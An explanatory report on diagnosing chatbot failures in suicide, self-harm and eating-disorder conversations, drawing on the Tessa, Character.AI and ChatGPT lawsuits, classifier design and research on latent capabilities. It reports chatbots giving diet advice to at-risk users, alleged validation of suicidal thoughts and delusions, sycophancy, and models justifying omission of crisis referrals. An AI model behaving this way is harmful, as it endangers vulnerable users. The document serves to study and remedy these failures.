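# Diagnosing documented chatbot failures in eating-disorder, self-harm and suicide conversations

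## The three incidents and the parts of a chatbot service

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Some chatbots have one narrow purpose, such as helping to prevent eating disorders. Others, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions on almost any subject, and people also talk to them about personal problems. Companies don't market these general chatbots as healthcare, but NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which 3 in 10 adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Some of these conversations go wrong, and it is hard to find out why, partly because a chatbot service has many parts and more than one company may control them.

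The earliest of the three best-documented incidents involved the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa, a chatbot that NEDA was promoting as it closed its helpline. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and its replies soon included weight-loss advice. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA blamed Cass, the company that operated Tessa, for making a change without its approval, but Cass said the contract covered the change.

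Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to characters. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had sexualized conversations with a *Game of Thrones* character before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to the newspaper Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle her suit and several others without admitting liability, and no court ruled on the merits of her claims.

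Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, used ChatGPT before he died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and says he misused the product. California has since coordinated the case with other suits over GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and in August 2026 a San Francisco judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

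The three incidents look similar, but a remedy that works for one might not work for another. If a model could have answered well but tended not to, its developer can retrain it. If it could not recognise the danger at all, the service needs a more capable model. If the fault was in what the operator built around the model, the operator has to redesign the product and may be able to leave the model alone. Character.AI changed its product by barring users under 18 from open-ended chats. OpenAI changed its model, as *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains.

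A wrong diagnosis can lead to a fix that leaves the cause in place. If NEDA's account of Tessa is correct, a better language model might have given Maxwell a better answer, but the operator could still have changed the chatbot without the charity's knowledge. Likewise, a ban on minors doesn't protect an adult having the same conversation with the same character. Lawsuits don't fully settle which part an engineer should examine first, because "design" in a complaint can cover both how a company trained its model and how it built the app. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the way it designed ChatGPT.

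### Prewritten and generated replies

A rule-based chatbot uses rules to pick each reply from a set that people wrote in advance. A rule might depend on a keyword in the user's message or the point reached in a script. Tessa began as a rule-based chatbot. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead the team that built it, told Michigan Public that the team did not think AI was ready for people with eating disorders, so they programmed every response beforehand.

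A generative model composes new text, so its replies may contain sentences that nobody has written or checked before. ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn from large collections of text to predict what comes next and then build each reply a fragment at a time. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said his company had added a generative question-and-answer feature to Tessa in 2022 as part of a systems upgrade. From then on, Tessa used two different kinds of system under the same name and in the same chat window.

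When a rule-based bot gives a bad reply, investigators can look for the person who wrote it. An auditor can also, in principle, read every reply before release, but this doesn't guarantee safety. In October 2022 the director of another eating-disorder organisation reported that Tessa had steered her away from "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws attributes that text to the prewritten script, not the generative feature, though the original designers deny writing it. Rules also fail when a user types something the rule writers didn't foresee, and a user in distress may then get a cheerful reply to a different question.

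An auditor can only sample a generative model's possible answers. The model usually picks among likely continuations with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers each time it is asked. A single good answer is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, while a single bad transcript proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often.

### One message through the service

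Suppose a user types that there doesn't seem to be much point in carrying on. The risk in this message is implicit, because a reader has to infer it. It would be explicit if the user had said they intended to die. Several components handle the message before and after the model writes its answer. Their order varies between products and some run at the same time, but the route below is fairly typical.

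The model rarely receives a user's message alone. The service also sends the earlier turns of the conversation and, if the product has a memory feature, notes from previous chats. The model can't take into account anything the service leaves out, so someone who described a suicidal plan on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday may come across as a person having a bad day. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, said the company was still researching how to make the model respond appropriately in a new chat after a user had expressed intent in an old one. Memory also carries a risk. Nolan writes that, according to some experts, a chatbot's recall of personal details is one of the features that encourage users to bond with it.

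The operator also adds a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude app, and they include guidance on sensitive conversations. On Character.AI, a persona, often written by another user, helps determine how the chatbot behaves. Instructions can fail by not addressing distress at all, or they can conflict with the model's training, for instance by calling for a companion who never breaks character. General-purpose chatbots also take on roles. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29, had confided for months in ChatGPT as a therapist named Harry. According to NPR, her human therapist did not know she was suicidal.

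A business can also connect its own software directly to a model through an API, without using the consumer app. It then writes its own system prompt, and the app's other protections may not apply. Anthropic's protocol on suicide risk, for example, describes automated detection in the company's consumer app. Two services that run the same model can therefore respond very differently to the same message.

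Next the model writes its reply, which depends heavily on its training. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for appropriate answers, judging what is appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from data that reflect Anthropic's idea of Claude's character. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If a user expresses suicidal intent, the model should also make a crisis referral, a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation, such as the 988 line in the United States.

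At this stage, the model may miss the danger. In an example from OpenAI, a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. The model may also detect the distress but respond badly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, is another hazard. OpenAI also concedes that parts of the safety training may degrade in a long exchange, so that ChatGPT points to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but many messages later gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Rottenberg's record with ChatGPT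 ran to nearly 1,800 pages.

A moderation classifier, a separate program, scores the user's message, the draft reply or both. Depending on the score, the service may block the reply, flag the conversation or pass it to a person. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against its models' safety training, and it has acknowledged that some content got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. Lowering the threshold for action is a difficult fix because the conversations in question are rare.

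In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It warned that small differences in method can significantly change the result for events this uncommon, and that its estimates might change materially. NPR was still using the figure in August 2026. Applied to 900 million users, it comes to 1.35 million people a week. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users by September, but an estimate from 2025 may not fit the users of late 2026. The percentage also does not measure harm or show how many of those people got a bad reply.

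When a group is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users in that 0.15% and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else. Among 100,000 users, 150 belong to the group, and the classifier finds 135 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,850, so nearly nine flags in ten are false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the 150. OpenAI describes the same trade-off between precision (how many of the flagged conversations really are unsafe) and recall (how many of the unsafe conversations the system catches), and says that useful recall means tolerating some false positives. A false alarm does little harm if it brings up a helpline number but much more if it locks an account or alerts a parent, which is a reason to set different thresholds for different actions.

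The interface then determines what the user sees, which can include more than the model's words. When a classifier on Claude.ai detects possible suicidal thoughts, the app displays a banner with crisis resources. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a separate detection system and doesn't appear again for about two hours. If our user's evening gets much worse an hour later, there may be no second banner, and any new referral has to come from the model. A transcript that preserves only the model's text could also make it look as if the service offered no help when a helpline number was on the screen.

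Age controls determine which version of the service a user gets. Claude.ai requires users to affirm that they are at least 18, and its classifiers flag those who state a younger age in conversation. OpenAI instead introduced a teen version, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI tries to estimate a user's age from signals such as activity times and conversation topics. In the institute's tests, accounts registered as adult never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

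The institute also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating openly on more than a dozen new teen accounts with linked parents, and no alert reached the parents. Alerts came only for accounts that had held such conversations for weeks. OpenAI disputes the test. Its spokesperson said in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* that linking accounts and activating alerts may take hours, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replies that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Whichever side is right, a parent could have set up the feature and received no alert that evening, even if the message was alarming.

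Human review, if it happens, comes last. In August 2025 OpenAI sent conversations about harming other people to a small review team, which could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative, who has to accept. If automated monitoring then detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person, and trained reviewers decide whether to send a short notice that includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. The feature covers our user only if they enrolled beforehand, and reviewers see only what the detector passes on.

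Reviewers can also be wrong. In a case about danger to others rather than self-harm, a complaint excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account in August 2025 and that a member of its safety team restored it the next day, calling the deactivation a mistake. The man was later charged with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats, so if the allegation is true, the software had detected the danger and a person overruled it.

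## Telling disposition, missing capability and system design apart

Any part of the system that handles a user's message can cause a bad reply, and the transcript often looks the same whichever part was at fault. A chatbot that answers a suicidal hint with small talk may have missed the hint, recognised it and carried on regardless, or kept to a persona that its operator told it never to drop. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on crisis conversations with user messages written by clinicians. They point out that a model that omits something gives the same output as one that can't do it. To tell these causes apart, an investigator has to change something and see whether the reply changes.

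### Unable, or able and not doing it

OpenAI researchers found the same problem in computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a language model that completes programs. The researchers gave it programming problems preceded by three solved examples, which were either correct or contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap between its performance after correct and buggy examples grew with the size of the model, which a simple lack of skill does not easily explain. The researchers attributed the gap to Codex continuing whatever it is given, so that it follows buggy code with more bad code even when it could do better.

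Their appendix on alignment defines a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task by prompting, by fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than the original training used, or by another technique that draws on latent abilities without adding new ones. A model also counts as capable if it succeeds at some other task that requires the same skill. For instance, a chatbot that can reliably explain why a stranger's forum post is worrying must be able to detect risk.

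Under the appendix's definition, a model is "intent misaligned" if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it can both output A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. The last condition is important for crisis conversations because a model may write an excellent reply to a suicidal person when someone asks for one, yet be unable to tell when a person needs it. These are only sufficient conditions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties". They also assumed, without testing it, that Codex could easily learn to recognise an instruction to write correct code.

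The user's preference is a poor standard here, because a person with anorexia may well prefer the diet advice. It makes more sense to let A be the response that a competent clinician would want. With that change, the three causes are:

- **Missing capability:** the model could not have produced the right response under any reasonable prompt or light retraining, for example because it cannot detect the risk.
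- **Disposition:** what a model tends to do in a given situation, as shaped by its training, among the things it is able to do. The failure is one of disposition if the model could have responded well and tended not to.
- **System design:** everything around the model that the operator chose, including instructions, persona, filters, memory, age checks, escalation and change control (who may alter the product, and with whose approval). The test is to keep the model fixed, change one of these and see whether the user would have got something better.

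In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and possesses it if it would perform well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Likewise, an investigator may ask a chatbot to answer as an experienced crisis counsellor would, but may not give it the finished reply to copy.

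A chatbot can also pass a test without having the capability being tested. If it includes a helpline number in its reply to every sad message, it will score perfectly on a test made up of suicidal messages, even if it can't tell them from other sad messages. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a check that rules this out. The output should change when the investigator alters something relevant to the task and stay the same when the investigator alters something irrelevant. For example, "There's no point in carrying on" and "there's no point in carrying on with this crossword" should get different replies, but a rewording of the first sentence should get much the same reply as the original.

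### Four skills in a crisis reply

A good reply in a crisis takes at least four skills: detecting the risk, knowing the right response, choosing it in the conversation, and sustaining it over many turns. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly divides AI systems' errors into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The paper stresses that these labels describe flaws in output and don't imply a human-like mind.

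Detection is hard to define because a model can encode a danger internally and still not act on it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that clinical hazards could be identified almost perfectly from models' internal activity, over 50 percentage points better than from their output. The best of four techniques for steering a model by changing its internal activity corrected fewer than a quarter of the misses. If neither a prompt nor light retraining can get a model to use this information, having it shouldn't count as detection, at least when a user is waiting for a reply.

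An investigator can test the model's knowledge separately by opening a new chat and asking what a good response to a suicidal friend would contain. If the model answers well there but badly in the real conversation, something other than missing knowledge caused the failure.

Another way to isolate a skill is to give the model the answers to the steps that come before it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this with models that handle images as well as text. It measures performance on a task with no help, with correct answers to the preliminary tasks, and with false ones. In a crisis conversation, the investigator could tell the model that the user is at risk. If the model then replies well, it probably failed earlier because it didn't detect the risk.

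*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on social-media posts about suicide or self-harm. Each post was presented in four versions: alone, with a label describing the content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped develop, and with both. Labels alone did not reliably make the replies safer, but the protocol did in nearly every comparison. This suggests that recognizing risk was often not the main obstacle, though a protocol may also prompt a model to look harder for risk.

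Sustaining a response is the least understood of these skills. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which tested ordinary tasks rather than crises, separates aptitude (roughly how well a model does in its better runs) from unreliability (the spread between its best and worst runs). Most of the decline in multi-turn conversations came from unreliability. A model that fails at message 60 may therefore still have the skill and show it on some runs.

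Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree about the cause. They argue that users reveal what they want in fragments and that the model guesses wrong. In their account, the chance of a given reply is a sum over the user's possible intents:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

Suppose a model infers that a user is suicidal in only 30% of long chats, and responds well 90% of the time when it does. If it never responds well otherwise, the user gets a good reply in 27% of these chats. An investigator might blame the low rate on a failure to sustain good responses, when the model is actually failing to detect the risk.

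### When the model follows a bad rule

A model can also cause harm by doing exactly what its developer wanted. For example, if its specification (the developer's written rules for how it should behave) tells it to support any weight goal a user sets, the model is following those rules when it helps an underweight user diet.

How to classify this failure depends on how the rule reached the model. It is a failure of disposition, originating in the specification, if the developer trained the rule in, and a failure of system design if the operator wrote it into the system prompt. Running the model without the system prompt helps to distinguish the two. The investigator should also compare the reply with the written rules. If the reply breaks a good rule, the model needs better training. If it follows a bad rule, the rule needs to be replaced, because training the model to be more obedient would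 only make it fail more consistently.

Sometimes people disagree about whether the rule is bad. When Rein and colleagues prompted models to compare their own replies with ones that met the clinicians' criteria, the models often wrote justifications for leaving out a crisis resource. A developer might reasonably have decided that pushing a helpline at every unhappy user drives people away. Whether the rule is bad is a clinical question that experiments on the model cannot settle.

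### The interventions

A model's replies vary from run to run, so one bad reply isn't enough to begin a diagnosis. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a bad reply may also reflect ambiguous wording or a scoring error. The investigator should generate the reply many times, try close variants of the message, and have people score the results without knowing which version they are reading. It also helps to change one thing at a time and to use the model version that was running on the day of the incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep system prompts, settings, component logs and records of changes, because outsiders can't reconstruct an incident without them.

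| Intervention | One result and what it would imply | The opposite result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Replies improve: the model has the capability, so look at its disposition or its instructions | Replies stay bad: weak evidence of a missing capability | The prompt gave away the answer, or nobody tried the right prompt |
| Shorten the conversation | Replies improve: the model has trouble sustaining a good response | Replies stay bad: length was not necessary for the failure | The cut removed confusing fragments, or removed the clues to risk |
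| Remove the persona | Replies improve: the operator's design contributed | Replies stay bad: the failure does not need the persona | Earlier turns still carry the character's voice, or the persona text also held safety rules |
| Ask the same model to judge the reply | It prefers a better reply: it probably knew the right response and did not choose it | It prefers the bad reply: it lacks knowledge or applies a different standard | Judging is easier than writing, the question hints at a fault, or the model favours length |
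| Bypass the app by using the API | Replies differ: something in the app affects them | Replies match: the model and the text it received are enough to cause the failure | The API test used another model version or left out the system prompt or memory |
| Inspect classifier logs | No flag: the classifier missed the risk or the threshold was too high | A flag but no action: escalation failed | The logs are incomplete, or the flag was for something else |
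| Retrain lightly | Replies improve on new conversations: the capability was latent | Replies stay bad: the capability may be missing | Training taught a new skill, or the training examples were poor |

Shortening the conversation is the intervention most likely to give a misleading result. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that a model became more likely to acknowledge risk as a user disclosed more risk factors, so a shorter chat may get a worse reply because it contains less evidence. The investigator should keep every warning sign and cut the rest. The investigator should also leave the surrounding software in place. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), all the models got worse in conversations with many turns when they worked alone, but with a document-retrieval system attached, their best runs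 stayed about as good and their results became less consistent.

Asking a model whether a reply was good invites it to find fault, so Rein and colleagues had it compare two replies, one that failed one of the clinicians' criteria and one that met it. They showed the replies in random order and asked which was the better message to send, without mentioning the criterion. They then revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. A model that gets both questions wrong can't detect the difference, while one that gets only the first wrong can detect it but doesn't favor the reply that meets the criterion. The second pattern was much more common. However, a preference between two finished replies doesn't explain why the model left something out while writing.

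To test an app's filters through the API, an investigator has to include the operator's instructions and the full conversation history. Otherwise the test removes several components at once, and a different response can't be attributed to the filters alone. Classifier logs need similar care, because a filter may be active but responding to the wrong thing. Rein and colleagues found a model whose filter blocked agitated conversations far more often than ones about suicide plans.

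Light retraining on good examples gives the strongest evidence that a model already had a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills in models behind a password, then tried to recover them without it. On tasks that required a long answer, a single high-quality example was often enough to recover most of the performance. Wrong examples, or ones the model couldn't imitate well, gave poorer results however many the researchers used. So an operator who retrains a model on badly written crisis replies and sees no improvement has learned little about what the model can do.

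### An invented case

A hypothetical companion app runs on another company's model, and its operator has written a persona that must never break character. After 60 messages, a user hints that everyone would be better off without them, and the companion replies affectionately and changes the subject. Investigators rebuild the conversation up to the hint and generate 100 replies under each condition. Clinicians judge 10 of the 100 replies from the app's original setup acceptable.

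The investigators first test the API with the same instructions and history, and get 12 acceptable replies. Chance can easily produce a difference of two, so the model and the text it received are enough to cause the failure. They then add a line saying that the user may be suicidal and get 18, which might be a small improvement or luck. When they replace that line with a short clinical protocol that doesn't mention this user's risk, they get 70.

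So the model can usually detect the hint, but it may have learned what to say from the protocol. The investigators therefore show it pairs of replies, one acceptable and one not, in random order. It selects the acceptable reply in 90 of 100 pairs, where guessing would give about 50. The model could probably recognize an acceptable reply but tended not to give one. Light retraining on 200 unrelated conversations raises the number of acceptable replies to 80, which also points to disposition.

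Now they look at what brings the disposition out:

| | Full conversation | Last ten messages, with every warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona | 10 | 30 |
| Without the persona | 40 | 85 |

Removing the persona adds 30 acceptable replies, and shortening the conversation adds 20. Doing both brings the total to 85, when adding the separate effects would bring it to only 60. The extra 25 come from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two changes. Removing the persona first adds 30 replies, but removing it after shortening the conversation adds 55, so a claim that the persona "caused 40% of the failure" would mean very little.

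A separate fault appears in the logs. The classifier scored the user's hint at 0.62, but the app shows a crisis banner only at 0.80 or above. A threshold of 0.60 would have triggered the banner for this message, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

My reading of such a result would be out of place in a courtroom, but an engineer could act on it.

The model had the capability but was disposed to stay in character, and the operator's persona and threshold made that disposition more dangerous. Either company could have prevented most of the bad replies. The figures give only odds for the one real user, since 60 of 100 replies were still bad without the persona.

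### Where the three causes blur

Causes also combine in real incidents. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain in which training and design choices, then the circumstances of use, lead to the visible error. They cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic. OpenAI later said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have combined to cause the problem. When a factor fits two categories, Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the one that helps to find a remedy, which seems right for chatbots too.

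A harder problem is that "could have done otherwise" depends on how much help is allowed. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure the help. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it has access to θ

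The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model. A short program means that the model already held most of what the task required. In the researchers' experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, some models needed only 151 kilobytes of additions to perform strongly. Models with only their initial training could need megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, and later training cut this by several orders of magnitude. The researchers found no principled point at which help stops being superficial, and they declined to choose one.

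Researchers draw the line between latent and missing capabilities in different places. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or internal steering can bring it out and absent if the model needs explicit training, whereas Chen and colleagues also call a capability latent if light fine-tuning brings it out. A model that responds well only after training on 200 examples would lack the capability under the first definition but have it under the second. Investigators can avoid much of this dispute by reporting how much help the model received along with the result, for example 70 acceptable replies in 100 with a short protocol and 80 after training on 200 conversations. They also have to say what rate they consider reliable enough, and 70 in 100 is low for crisis conversations.

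An operator can still be at fault when the model lacks a capability. Suppose the companion app had used a small, cheap model that never got beyond 15 acceptable replies, whatever the prompt or retraining. There would be a design error as well as a missing capability, because the operator chose that model and offered it to lonely people at night when it could have paid for a stronger one or arranged for a person to take over. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do in general from what it can do in a particular deployment, with its own prompts, filters and users. A model may do well on a published test but fail when given a romantic persona, and usually only the operator can check for that before release.

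## Grading lawsuits, transcripts and company statements as evidence

Outsiders can rarely run such experiments on a real incident. They usually have a lawsuit, some excerpts from the chats and a few sentences from a company spokesperson, and everyone who supplied this material has a stake in how people read it. It can still be good evidence on some points. It helps to grade each claim separately, because one document may contain both a dated message that anyone with the logs could check and a sweeping statement about the company's motives that no log would settle. Four grades are enough:

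| Grade | What supports the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The operator's complete records on the point, which an outsider has checked, or a controlled test of the same version | Server logs that identify the model behind a reply |
| B | An original record with relevant parts missing, or an admission that hurts the party making it | A full transcript without the system prompt |
| C | A specific claim by an interested party that a known record could confirm or refute | "He told the chatbot his age on Monday" |
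| D | A conclusion or characterization that no single record would settle | "The company built it to create dependence" |

A claim with a low grade has little support so far, but it may still be true. The grade also depends on what question the evidence is used to answer. A transcript may be B evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but a theory about why the chatbot wrote it is usually a D if it's based on the transcript alone.

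### Why the chatbot wrote it, and whether it caused the death

The plaintiffs in a wrongful-death suit have to show both that something was wrong with the product and that it led to the death, so a complaint tends not to separate the two claims. An engineer mainly needs to know why the chatbot replied as it did. If a reply encouraged a user's suicide, the developer should fix the problem whether or not the reply changed what the user did.

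The two questions also need different evidence. Investigators can give the same model the same conversation and generate another hundred replies. But nobody can observe how a person's last months would have gone without the chatbot, so a court judging what caused a death has to rely on medical history, the timing of events, what family and friends noticed and expert opinion.

A federal ruling of April 2026 illustrates the difference between explaining a chatbot's output and establishing what caused a death. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. The two estates sued separately. OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss the federal case because of the one in state court, but he refused. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned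 that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his that way. Both suits concern the same man's chats, so one explanation of the model's output would serve for both, but the courts will have to consider the cause of each death separately. The ruling as quoted also calls the model "GPT-o4", presumably meaning GPT-4o, so even a court document may be an unreliable source for the model version.

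OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit is mostly about what caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's position that a "full reading" of his chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. Even if a jury agreed, its verdict would not explain why the model wrote what it did.

Knowing how a conversation ended can also distort how someone judges the replies. An ambiguous sentence looks much worse to a reader who knows that the user died two days later. Clinicians who score replies to diagnose a chatbot's failures should see the conversation only up to the reply they are scoring and should not be told the outcome.

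### What each kind of document can show

A complaint alleges facts that the plaintiff has yet to prove. Lawyers with the user's chat history can quote it accurately and still give a misleading impression, since they will choose the worst passages.

The petition behind the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) applies the word "design" to several different kinds of alleged problem. In November 2025, plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one court to handle eight ChatGPT cases together. They alleged that ChatGPT fostered dependence through persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push for longer conversations and constant availability. They also alleged an "inability to recognize crisis", and called all of these "design-based harms". To an engineer, memory is part of the system design, sycophancy is a disposition, and an inability to recognize a crisis, if real,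 is a missing capability. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* rightly warns that the petition is a "partisan presentation", but it is still a useful guide to what the plaintiffs will try to prove.

A defendant's answer is selective too, since a company can quote the chatbot's helpful replies as easily as the family can quote the harmful ones. Appealing to the full chat history is the right kind of argument, but readers cannot check it if they have only the company's excerpts.

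Settlements provide no evidence about the model. The Character.AI settlement, for instance, came without an admission of liability. Early rulings provide little evidence, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Letting the case continue therefore doesn't make those facts any more certain.

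A trial can provide stronger evidence by testing claims about cause. In June 2026 a California judge refused to overturn a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube over harm to a minor. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes the judge's finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content on the platform. Meta expects to win on appeal. Design and content may be harder to separate for a chatbot. Other users supply most of what people see on Instagram, whereas OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies, so the content is partly a result of the design.

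Transcripts are better evidence than either side's summary of them. They show what the chatbot wrote, in what order, and how much the user had disclosed before each reply. They can sometimes provide evidence against a suspected cause. For example, if a chatbot identified a message as a sign of suicidal intent but continued the harmful conversation, it could probably detect the risk. But a transcript usually omits the model version, the system prompt, any notes from the memory feature and anything the classifiers did. Users can also edit a message or ask for another reply, so the surviving text may be only one branch of the conversation.

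The date of a chat does not reliably identify the model. Courthouse News reports that GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 but that GPT-4o remained available, so two people using ChatGPT on the same evening that autumn might have been using different models. Even knowing that the model was GPT-4o does not identify the version. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports that OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic update of April 2025, so a GPT-4o chat from that spring could come from before, during or after the faulty release.

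Company statements are first-hand. Only OpenAI can look up which model answered a user, how the classifiers scored the conversation and whether anyone reviewed it. But its staff write public statements knowing that plaintiffs' lawyers will read them, so an admission that damages the company deserves more weight than a reassurance. OpenAI's concession in August 2025 that its safety training may degrade in long conversations is grade B evidence that the problem exists, but not that it occurred in any particular chat. OpenAI's statements about how it trains its models describe how it wants them to behave, which may differ from how they do behave.

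Lawsuits are also useless for estimating how often chatbots fail. Families sue after a catastrophe, so court files contain few conversations in which the chatbot gave a terrible reply but the user came to no harm, and even fewer in which it helped. Thirty lawsuits could result from a very rare failure or from a fairly common one that seldom leads to a lawsuit.

### The litigation as of December 2026

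Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in, or likely to join, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco that lets one judge manage cases raising similar questions. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for coordination on February 3, 2026, when it covered 12 cases. OpenAI had supported coordination, while Matthew Raine (Adam's father) and First County Bank, which represents Adams' estate, had opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination trial judge took over, which stopped new motions over discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's records.

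Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of cases could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years. In August, Schulman approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee (MLex), and Focal News counted 33 cases by December 1. There appears to be no ruling on the merits, discovery order or trial date yet, so the plaintiffs' claims about the model remain untested in court.

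One of the main legal disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Traditional product liability law applies only to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court accepts this description, the product liability claims could fail, though the plaintiffs also allege negligence. Lawyers disagree about the closest precedent, the Character.AI litigation. National Law Review reads an early ruling in that case as treating the chatbot as a product, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open when the case settled. Resolving the dispute would not explain why a chatbot gave a particular reply, but it matters to a diagnosis mainly because a claim about defective design gives plaintiffs a reason to demand design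 documents and test results.

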